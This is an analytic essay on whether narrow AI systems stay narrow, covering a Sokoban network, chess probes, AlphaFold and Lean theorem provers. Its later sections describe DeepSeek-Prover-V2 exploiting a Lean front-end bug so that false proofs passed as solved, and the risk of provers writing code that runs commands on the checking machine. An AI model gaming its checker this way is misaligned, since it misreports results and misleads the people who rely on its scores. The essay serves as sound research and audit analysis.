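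A similar network learned by itself to get extra thinking time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it commits to a push. Training encourages this behaviour, and can do so simply because circling leads to better results. This is a small case of a narrow system acquiring a useful resource, but the network does it through ordinary moves in the game and doesn't need to represent computers or computation.

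In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to trace how the network constructs a plan. It stores its activations in 96 grids, called channels, that match the board's layout. In a "right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. The network extends planned paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps. If two routes remain, the one with higher activations suppresses the other.

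When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes both stayed active. Erasing what the 59 path-holding channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The Sokoban network therefore develops competing plans and uses their relative strength to drop one. The Leela studies have not established that Leela does this.

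Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real mesa-optimizer. They argue that the path activations work partly as estimates of value, and that these estimates differ from the reward used in training. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the activations don't represent a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the target first. They describe the difference between the estimates and the reward as harmless, and they could exploit it to make the network take the longer of two paths.

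The decoded plans contain only squares, obstacles and directions of movement. When the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level using the same kind of plan. These results support the argument from narrow systems because they show that training can produce an internal search whose known contents stay within the game.

### Content beyond the board

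However, the known contents depend on what researchers looked for. Jenner and colleagues trained their probe to find a chess move, and Bush and colleagues trained theirs to find the movements of boxes and the player, so neither probe could have detected anything else. Lin and colleagues did not choose their features in advance, but they checked their interpretations against rules about chess, and some features remained difficult to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of their 96 channels. There is no particular reason to suspect that the unexplained parts concern the outside world, but these studies did not test for this.

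Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether small language models represent player skill, which is not shown on the board. The models were trained only to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million Lichess games. A probe could tell with 90.5 per cent accuracy whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, compared with 69.3 per cent on a random network. The larger model also used this information. In games that began with 20 random moves, shifting its activations towards high skill raised its win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

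A player's skill is a fact about a person, so even a model trained only on chess can represent something outside the rules and the position. This is a very small step towards a wider world model. The models learned to estimate skill because human games carry evidence of it, and the estimate helps to predict a player's next move. Karvonen's models were far from superhuman, so they aren't counterexamples to the claim that no superhuman narrow system has acquired a wider model. But they show that the choice of training data can affect what a system models, even when all the data is chess.

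Failing to find content in a network is much harder to interpret than finding it. Karvonen recounts that researchers studying a network that played Othello at first could not read the board from its activations with linear probes. Later researchers succeeded by training linear probes to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", so the information had been there in a form the first probes did not test for. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess is unusual because researchers can list every legal move and check a network's output against a strong engine. They have no comparable list of everything a network might represent about the outside world.

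### A test for a wider world model

A direct test would start with a specific fact about the outside world that could be inferred from the network's input, since no network could learn it otherwise. One candidate is the opponent's computing power. Leela's original network receives earlier positions as well as the current one, so the opponent's recent moves might reveal it.

Researchers could record games against one engine running on a fast computer and on a slow one, then train a probe to tell the two apart from Leela's activations. They would need to match the positions for obvious clues, such as the number of pieces left, and run the same probe on the raw input and on a random network. They would also need opponents that were weak for a different reason, such as a poor evaluation function, because otherwise the probe might detect only that the opponent plays badly, which is a fact about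 chess rather than about the computer's speed.

If the probe succeeded, the next step would be to alter the activations it identified and see whether Leela's moves changed. Patching could then show whether the change also affected Leela's representations of later moves. That would distinguish information the network only stores from information it uses to plan.

The experiment would also need a control network, rewarded during training for responding to the opponent's computing power. If the probe couldn't find information about that power in the control, failing to find it in Leela would be little evidence that Leela lacked it. Researchers could then repeat the test on networks of several sizes trained on the same games. If the probe found the information in the control but in none of the others, that would support the claim that greater capability had not widened what they modelled, at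 least for this fact. If only the larger networks contained the information, and it affected their plans, that would be evidence against the claim.

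## What can AlphaFold show if it hardly searches?

Protein-structure predictors appear alongside chess and Go engines as examples in the argument from narrow systems. The best-known predictor is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, scientists had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes.

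Unlike a chess engine, AlphaFold doesn't look for moves that beat an opponent, so its value as evidence depends on whether it searches at all.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of the program. AlphaFold 2 first looks through databases for proteins with related sequences and lines up the sequences position by position. This alignment contains clues about the protein's shape, because if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Positions that change together are therefore probably close together. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structures of a few related proteins as templates.

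The network turns this material into two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, describing how the two relate in space. A series of 48 blocks updates both tables and passes information between them. The blocks update the pair table by considering amino acids three at a time, as triangles. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The network therefore revises its entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and repeats this with every other amino acid in place of B.

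The next part of the network converts the tables into positions. It treats the amino acids as separate rigid pieces, starts them all at the same point, then moves and rotates them in several rounds. The chain can break during these rounds, which lets every part of the protein adjust at once. AlphaFold feeds the result back into the network, for four passes in all. It returns a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

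DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, to reduce the distance between predicted and real atom positions. The team also used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures.

### Accuracy in a blind test

Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition ask research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 round, CASP14. To measure its accuracy, Jumper and colleagues laid each predicted structure over the experimental one and found the distance between the two positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom. They dropped the largest 5 per cent of these distances, squared the rest, averaged the squares and took the square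 root. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Dropping 5 per cent keeps a loose end of the chain from dominating the result, but it can also hide real mistakes.

AlphaFold's median error on the CASP14 proteins was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative of known structure in the training data, the median error was 1.46 Å. This task has no human champion, so the natural comparison is with laboratory experiments, whose accuracy AlphaFold rivalled for most of the CASP14 proteins.

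AlphaFold reached this accuracy without choosing any actions. It receives a sequence, returns coordinates and stops. Its prediction doesn't change the protein, whereas a chess engine's move changes the position it must evaluate next. After making a prediction, AlphaFold gets no feedback on whether it was right. During training, its feedback came from known protein structures and the predictions of an earlier network. Unlike AlphaZero, it therefore falls outside Carlsmith's category of agentic planning.

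### Signs of search inside and outside the network

To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate readout for each of the 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures over the four passes. For the protein LmrP, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the structure changed several times and needed nearly all the blocks. Jumper and colleagues write that the network "searches and rearranges" parts of such a protein before settling.

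Search, as used so far, means choosing among several candidates, but the intermediate structures show only one, which changes over time. Each readout had to produce a single structure, however, so we can't tell from ORF8 whether the network compares alternatives.

In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, to predict the final distances between amino acids from each layer's pair table. By the ninth layer, the decoded distances were accurate enough to rebuild a recognisable version of the fold. Accuracy then levelled off in the middle layers and rose again near the end. Violations of the triangle rule rose, fell and rose again before a final drop. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network alternates between drawing on the related sequences and correcting the geometry. But randomly rearranged errors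 of similar sizes produced a similar trend, so Khire and colleagues leave open whether the network is actively repairing its distances. Either way, repeatedly correcting one structure would not amount to comparing several.

AlphaFold's predictions also involve a simple search outside the network. For each protein, DeepMind ran five trained versions of AlphaFold 2 and kept the most confident prediction. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, normally generates 25 candidates and picks the one with the best score, which combines confidence with penalties for some physical errors. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the top-ranked predictions for antibodies attached to their targets kept improving with up to 1,000 random starting points. Generating candidates and keeping the best one fits the definition of search,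 but each candidate is generated without using the others. This is much closer to Jones's model of a player who draws many random numbers and keeps the highest than to AlphaZero's tree search.

### A learned energy function

Inside a cell, a protein tends to fold into the shape with the lowest free energy. Older prediction programs such as Rosetta scored possible shapes with a hand-designed energy function, then searched for the one with the best score. This is difficult because the energy function has to be accurate and the number of possible shapes is enormous.

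Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function, meaning a score that is best near the protein's real shape. They don't claim that this score equals the physical free energy. In their account, the network uses the related sequences to find roughly where the best shape lies, and its later layers improve the structure from there. They compare these layers to an "unrolled optimizer", in which a fixed series of layers replaces a loop that keeps improving a solution.

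To test the proposal, they separated judging a structure from finding one. They took 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no related sequences. They hid the template's own sequence and most of its side chains so that AlphaFold could not just recognise a match. They scored the decoy by multiplying together AlphaFold's two confidence measures and the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output.

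The rank correlation between these scores and the decoys' true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. DeepAccNet, a program built to evaluate structures, reached 0.831, and Rosetta's energy function reached 0.760. AlphaFold's scores should have been poor if it needed related sequences to evaluate structures. It also beat every ranking method entered in CASP14 on that competition's proteins, which makes it less likely that the first result came from memorizing particular structures.

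When AlphaFold had neither a template nor related sequences, it predicted the same 133 proteins badly, with an average TM score of 0.408. TM scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that two structures share the same overall fold. So AlphaFold could recognise a good structure that it could not find, like a chess engine with a strong evaluation function and very little search.

*In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* gives an example of how much the related sequences contribute. The study used simulated evolution to create a protein with a fold unlike any observed in nature. AlphaFold 3's average confidence in its prediction was 41.6 when it had only the sequence, and 95.9 when it also had an alignment of related sequences from the simulation. These are confidence scores, so they don't establish that the second structure is right.

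Roney and Ovchinnikov also tried supplying the missing search. They used one copy of AlphaFold to generate structures and a second to score them, then repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the second copy's confidence score. This substantially improved 50 of 123 predictions made without related sequences, but in other cases the process got stuck on a poor structure.

### Tests against basic physics

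Some proteins switch between two stable shapes, and a good energy function should score both well. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes*, generated more than 280,000 predictions for 93 such proteins. AlphaFold 2 produced both shapes for only about a quarter of them, even though the structures were probably in its training data. Its confidence scores also counted against some predictions that matched experiments. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes AlphaFold's predictions of switched shapes to memorized structures.

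In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) on proteins with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to the protein. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids help hold the negatively charged ATP in a pocket on CDK2's surface. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, then ran each program on the altered protein. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay in the pocket.

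| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Share of time bound in simulation | Where the four programs put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket, close to its real position |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | In the pocket, with small shifts |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Fully inside the pocket (two programs) or still drawn towards it (two) |
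| Amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | In the pocket |

The glycine result is less damaging than it looks, because in the simulation ATP also binds to that version of the protein much of the time. The other two replacements are better tests, and the programs were clearly wrong on both, with atoms overlapping in several predictions. Three of the four programs made much the same errors with MEK1, a protein-ligand pair absent from their training data, so the errors were not limited to a protein they had seen in training.

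Masters and colleagues then applied the same three changes to 285 protein-ligand pairs, using only AlphaFold 3. Among its more confident predictions, 78 per cent placed the ligand correctly before the changes, and between 42 and 52 per cent, depending on the change, still placed it there afterwards. AlphaFold 3 did respond to the altered pockets, but far too little. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 also showed some sensitivity to physics when the researchers replaced ATP's negative groups with more and more positive ones. Both programs eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket.

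These results don't refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested a different version of AlphaFold on whole protein shapes and removed the related sequences. Masters and colleagues left those sequences available. They point out that changing a few amino acids probably doesn't change which related proteins and templates the database search returns, so much of the input still pointed to the original structure. AlphaFold may be able to assess how well a sequence fits a shape but give that too little weight when the related sequences point to a familiar structure. Making the same replacements in the related sequences would help to show whether AlphaFold lacks this ability or gives it too little weight.

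Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to sample both the rare and the common structures that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, can produce. He too found a mixture: the program had learned physically reasonable changes of shape, but it favoured structures close to those in its training data.

AlphaFold's domain model therefore seems to represent the contents of the Protein Data Bank better than it represents the forces between atoms. Jumper and colleagues similarly describe the training goal as predicting the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". This also explains some successes. AlphaFold 2 had no way to predict a zinc ion, but it correctly arranged the amino acids around one because proteins of that kind appear in the archive with zinc attached. Karvonen's chess models similarly learned to estimate player skill from its effects on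 the data.

AlphaFold's accuracy did not require a full model of physics, let alone of the wider world. That is consistent with the claim that capability doesn't by itself widen what a system models. But a system that can rely on familiar patterns has little need for a deeper model, so AlphaFold is weaker evidence for this claim where no such patterns are available.

### How structure predictors widened

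AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures from amino acids. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions, chemically modified amino acids and ligands. Abramson and colleagues describe the changes that made this possible. The new version accepts a ligand as a line of text that encodes its chemical structure. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, rather than building structures from amino-acid pieces. This method, called diffusion, works for any kind of molecule. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company also owned by Alphabet, also trained the model on a much larger share of the Protein Data Bank.

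The result was a large gain in accuracy on the new tasks. In a standard test of ligand placement, AlphaFold 3 came within 2 Å of the right position 80.5 per cent of the time, or 93.2 per cent when given the pocket's location, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. Masters and colleagues put the previous best result without that information at 38 per cent. But AlphaFold 3 still sometimes produces overlapping atoms or the mirror image of part of a molecule. According to *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), the training of AlphaFold 3 and related programs mostly doesn't penalise such errors directly.

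Abramson and colleagues found that some of the new abilities leveled off early in training and then declined while others still needed more training, so they changed how often training drew on each dataset. In this case, widening the model's range took continual adjustment by its designers.

One earlier extension fits this account less well. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on single protein chains, but soon after its release, users found that simple changes to the input let it predict how separate proteins fit together. DeepMind later trained a version specifically for that task. AlphaFold 2 could therefore do somewhat more than it was trained to do, though the extra ability was still protein structure prediction, and people had to change the input to use it.

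The newest systems also estimate how strongly a ligand binds, which cannot be read from a structure alone. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that predicts binding strength and finds possible binding pockets from a protein's sequence. The company says IsoDDE estimates binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods and more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy at placing ligands in the cases least like the training data. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) gives the success rate on such cases as 50 per cent.

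The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody outside the company has replicated these results. The system is fully proprietary, and outside scientists don't know how to reproduce it, according to Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*. The company set out to provide binding strength, a new kind of output, because drug designers need it. But without details of the training, we can't tell how much of IsoDDE's wider ability came from new data and how much from a better method. The company also combines these models with AI agents, a different kind of system.

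### A hard problem solved without an agent

AlphaFold solved much of the problem of predicting protein structure, which had been open for more than 50 years, without pursuing any goal in the world. Many people would have guessed that solving it required something like a scientist. AlphaFold's success weakens Carlsmith's argument from usefulness a little, because at least one very valuable task did not need a planner with a broad picture of the world.

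How far the AlphaFold example generalises depends on how unusual its task was. Experimenters had spent decades building an archive of solved protein structures, and there was a clear way to measure success on new ones. People still decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. Someone who wanted to automate running a company would have no comparable archive of correct answers, and would need the system to respond to the results of its decisions.

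AlphaFold is much weaker evidence about the effects of strong search. Training rewarded it for matching known structures, which didn't encourage unexpected ways of achieving a result, such as the tic-tac-toe network crashing its opponents. AlphaFold did learn a shortcut, relying on familiar shapes, but the shortcut involved only protein structure and mostly made its predictions worse in unfamiliar cases.

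A better test of search would use AlphaFold as the scoring function for a program that designs proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov tried a small version of this, adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold gave high confidence that it would fold into a chosen shape. A stronger search might find sequences that score well only because AlphaFold scores them wrongly, much as the Go adversaries found positions that KataGo misevaluated. The program could still propose only chains of amino acids. However, someone could manufacture those chains, and a new protein's effects in a living cell depend on far more than its score.

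## How narrow are theorem provers, and what happens when the proof checker has a fault?

A search guided by AlphaFold could go wrong wherever AlphaFold's scores are wrong. Theorem provers, which are programs that write proofs, seem to avoid this problem because a second program, the proof checker, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Provers therefore combine strong search with an unusually reliable score. They are less convincing as examples of narrow systems, since many recent provers started out as general language models.

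### A small proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, with a proof checker built in. Suppose we want to prove that if A implies B, then either A is false or B is true. In Lean, the statement and its proof can look like this:

```
theorem example_one (A B : Prop) : (A → B) → (¬A ∨ B) := by
  intro h
  by_cases hA : A
  · exact Or.inr (h hA)
  · exact Or.inl hA
```

The first line states the theorem. The second assumes that A implies B and calls this assumption h, which leaves "not A, or B" as the goal. The third splits the proof into two cases. If A is true, h gives us B, the right-hand side of the goal. If A is false, we already have the left-hand side. This completes the proof, which is a shortened version of one that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to prove theorems, wrote for a user of the Lean community's public forum. The user posted the original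 in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025).

Commands such as "intro" and "by_cases" are called tactics. Lean's front end reads the text, runs the tactics and prints any errors. It turns the tactics into a much more detailed proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. The placeholder "sorry" stands for a missing piece of proof. People use it to sketch an argument before filling in the details, and Lean normally warns them that the proof is incomplete.

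### Proving as search

Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a one-player game. The position is the list of remaining goals and known facts, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. AlphaZero chooses from a fixed list of chess moves, but a tactic can contain any formula or the name of any known theorem, so nobody can list the possible moves in advance. Modern provers use a language model to suggest moves that are likely to help. Progress is also hard to measure, because Lean has no equivalent of counting pieces in chess, and the checker doesn't show whether a half-finished proof is one step from the end or useless.

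Some provers build a tree of partial proofs, running one tactic at a time and continuing from the most promising position. Others write a whole proof, submit it to Lean and start again if it fails. The second method is also search, of the same simple kind as AlphaFold 3's, in which the prover generates many candidates and the checker picks out one that works.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof searches one step at a time. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making its rewarded attempts more likely.

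People have written few formal proofs for a model to learn from, so DeepMind trained Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching over possible proof steps. It could learn even from a mistranslated problem by showing that it was false. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof's language model, which improved the next search. AlphaZero improves in the same way, except that it learns from the results of games instead of from a proof checker.

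AlphaProof also kept training during the competition. It generated variations of a contest problem, which might be special cases or weaker forms of the same claim. It tried to prove them and learned from the successful proofs until it could solve the original. This extra training was narrower than the earlier training because it made the system better at one problem.

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which derives new facts from a diagram by fixed rules. Some problems can't be solved from the original diagram, so the system also proposes extra points and lines. In the geometry problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it added a point that formed a right angle with two existing points. The new point created several pairs of similar triangles, which the system used to complete the proof. It solved the problem 19 seconds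 after receiving it in formal language. DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for the first version.

Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

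The systems had some advantages over the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The result puts the systems close to the best school-age mathematicians but doesn't show that they rivalled the best mathematicians in the world. Provers of this period therefore satisfy the first premise of the argument from narrow systems less clearly than chess engines do.

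### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes using a general model to plan proofs and a smaller, specialised one to complete them.

The general model, DeepSeek-V3, first works through a theorem in ordinary language. It then writes a sketch in Lean that breaks the proof into smaller statements, called subgoals, with a placeholder for the proof of each. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove the subgoals one by one, using the earlier ones as known facts. If it proves them all, their proofs combine into a complete proof of the theorem.

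The finished prover works in a similar style. In one example from Jiang's thread, it had to show that |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 for any nonzero x. It first proved that (x + 1/x)² ≥ 4 by rewriting the left side as (x − 1/x)² + 4. The original claim then followed.

To train the finished prover, Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of problems that the small model could not solve in one go but could solve in pieces. They joined each proof to the general model's reasoning and trained a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V3 on the results, along with a larger set of proofs without written reasoning. In each round of the reinforcement learning that followed, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, although early in training the model also lost some reward for leaving out steps it had planned. Finally, they used the large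 model's output to train a new 7-billion-parameter version, which went through the same reinforcement learning.

Their main test was miniF2F, a set of problems from school mathematics and competitions, with 244 reserved for testing. These are the results when the models wrote out their reasoning first:

| Attempts allowed per problem | 7-billion-parameter version | 671-billion-parameter version |
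|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% |

More attempts helped both versions, but the gains became much smaller after the first few dozen. The large version also solved 37.1 per cent of the test problems in ProofNet, which come from undergraduate textbooks, and 49 of the 658 in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult competition for university students. On 15 recent problems from an American high-school competition, it proved 6 when given the answers. DeepSeek-V3, the general model it came from, only had to find the answers and got 8 right.

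These were the best published results for a prover of this kind in April 2025, but newer systems have since replaced that prover. Goedel-Prover-V2 followed in August 2025 and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) in December. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had cited Goedel-Code-Prover, which proves that computer programs are correct, and Numina-Lean-Agent, whose developers call it a "general agentic reasoning system" for formal mathematics. General models now write long formal proofs as well. Anthropic has announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by its model Claude.

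### Narrow outputs and broad training

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does a narrow job, but its training was broad. The large version began as DeepSeek-V3, so it started with whatever DeepSeek-V3 had learned about people, computers and the rest of the world. Training on Lean proofs then changed what it usually writes, but there is no particular reason to think this erased the earlier knowledge. Even when it isn't asked to explain its reasoning, the model often adds short comments in ordinary language to its proofs, which is a small sign of its origins.

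AlphaProof also began as a pre-trained language model. AlphaGeometry 2 is harder to classify because DeepMind says its language model was based on Gemini but trained from scratch on synthetic data, which suggests that it shares Gemini's design but not what Gemini learned in training.

Older symbolic provers, which contain no language model, fit the argument from narrow systems much better. They apply fixed, hand-programmed rules of inference to the assumptions until they reach the goal or run out of time. Such a prover could search for years without learning anything about the outside world, because it has no means of learning and no information to learn from. The symbolic engine in AlphaGeometry 2 also works this way, but it is paired with a language model that suggests constructions.

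Language-model provers show that developers can train a broad model to do one job very well and usually produce the kind of output they want. They can't show that a system stays narrow as it grows more capable, because they weren't narrow to begin with. Training them this way is closer to instructing a model to do one job than to limiting it to a fixed list of moves, as in AlphaZero.

A prover's output format also provides less protection than that of a chess network, which doesn't write code. Lean is a full programming language, and its code can do things other than prove theorems. A user in Jiang's thread pointed out that a prover could in principle write code that ran commands on the computer checking its proofs. Another thought this very unlikely because the training data would not contain such code, but Alex Meiburg replied that the underlying language model had certainly seen some.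 Nobody in the thread reported a prover doing this, and Meiburg did not think people needed to worry until one did.

### The fault in Lean's front end

Within a day of DeepSeek's release, Lean users noticed that two of the proofs printed in its paper could not be right. One ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Both used a tactic that searches Lean's library for a useful next step. When this search can't finish the goal, Lean is supposed to fill the gap with a placeholder and warn the user.

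DeepSeek was using an old version of Lean, in which certain other errors in the same proof could suppress the warning about a missing step. Lean then printed no errors and no warning about that step, but it never recorded the theorem as proved. The proof never reached the kernel, so the kernel had not accepted a false proof. DeepSeek's software probably relied on Lean's messages, as the previous version of the prover had done, and it counted the theorem as solved.

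One standard tool for double-checking Lean proofs would also have missed this, because it rechecks the theorems that Lean has recorded, and here there was nothing to recheck. A simpler test, checking whether the theorem existed in Lean, would have worked. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) recommended several checks to DeepSeek, including one that would have failed for this reason.

Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, classified the problem as a user interface bug rather than a failure of Lean's logic. Nobody could have used the false theorem to prove anything else. Lean's developers had already removed the original form of the bug in version 4.13, apparently through a change made for other reasons. According to Zhu's *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025), a related form remained until they fixed it in May 2025 for version 4.20.

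### How many proofs it affected

The damage at first looked worse than it was. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, relaying Lean users' suspicions that DeepSeek's PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". Only the two printed examples were public at the time, and both came from the small version of the model.

Lean users then checked all 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. One relied on the fault, but it was not for one of the test problems behind the 88.9 per cent score. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool called SafeVerify, and all of them passed. He also found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. After he corrected them, the score became 47 out of 657.

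The fault affected the small model's results more. Ren and colleagues had originally reported that it solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model could not. In a passage headed "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they credited an unusual technique that appeared often in its proofs. That technique was part of what triggered the fault. DeepSeek later revised the paper to say that the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, and withdrew the faulty miniF2F proof. So three false proofs are publicly documented, and the total is probably somewhat higher. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) also say in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the fault affected at least three.

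### Did the model treat the step as legitimate?

DeepSeek's training could have produced these proofs without the model representing the fault. Suppose a theorem is too hard for the model, and 31 of its 32 attempts fail. The other happens to trigger the fault and receives a reward of 1. The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group. In a simple version of this calculation, the false proof scores 0.97 above the group's average. If half the attempts at a theorem succeed, each correct proof scores only 0.5 above the average. Training then makes the false proof's unusual features more likely to appear again.

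Rute suggests in another thread, *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), that the step may have looked legitimate to the model. This is plausible for the faulty miniF2F proof, in which the model asked Lean to search its library when it needed the well-known inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Such searches are normal, and a human might have expected the library to contain the result. GasStationManager, a forum user who develops SafeVerify, similarly says of such a model that "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

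The PutnamBench examples are harder to explain as ordinary mistakes. Zhu, who worked out how the fault operated, at first thought the combination was a coincidence. He changed his mind because the small model had introduced a concept with no obvious mathematical purpose, and that concept helped hide the missing step. This is good evidence that training had reinforced the combination, but much weaker evidence that the model understood what the combination did.

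If the model had understood that it could get any theorem past the checker, we would expect it to do so more often. Rute raised this puzzle, and one reply was that training may not have lasted long enough for the trick to spread. That could be true, but only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs used the trick. The model's written reasoning might help settle the question, but the small model's extra PutnamBench results came from a mode without written reasoning, so researchers would need to study its activations, as others have done with chess networks.

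Whatever the model represented, it exploited the software that scored its work, and all it gained was a higher score on the theorem it had been given. It did not look for more computing power, alter the records of its results or try to affect anything after the check, any of which would be evidence of a goal beyond the task. Submitting text that a faulty checker accepts is not evidence of such a goal, just as the tic-tac-toe network's distant moves were not evidence that it had a goal of crashing other programs.

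The case doesn't show whether greater capability makes a prover more or less likely to exploit a fault. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover, says he never saw it use the tactic involved, although it faced the same kind of check. The newer, stronger system did use it. But within the new generation, the small model used the trick repeatedly, while the large one seems to have used it once. That single use is inferred from DeepSeek's lowering the large model's count in the relevant category by one when it withdrew the faulty miniF2F proof. Differences in training could explain all of these results.

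### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Later audits suggest that false proofs are now a smaller problem than faulty statements. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) examined 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover, a similar system. All of DeepSeek's proofs passed the strictest check. DeepSeek had first released 439 proofs and then withdrawn one, so the audit probably examined the corrected collection.

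Eleven of the Kimina proofs passed only a looser check. They used a tactic that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result, so they rely on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel. This doesn't make the proofs wrong. GasStationManager had found the same eleven a year earlier and, with the help of a language model, looked at one; that proof used the tactic to count the members of a small set.

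Yang and colleagues also found that Goedel-Prover-V2's published proof files for miniF2F contained only the problem statements, with placeholders where the proofs should be. The prover's reported score may still be accurate, but nobody outside the project can check it from those files.

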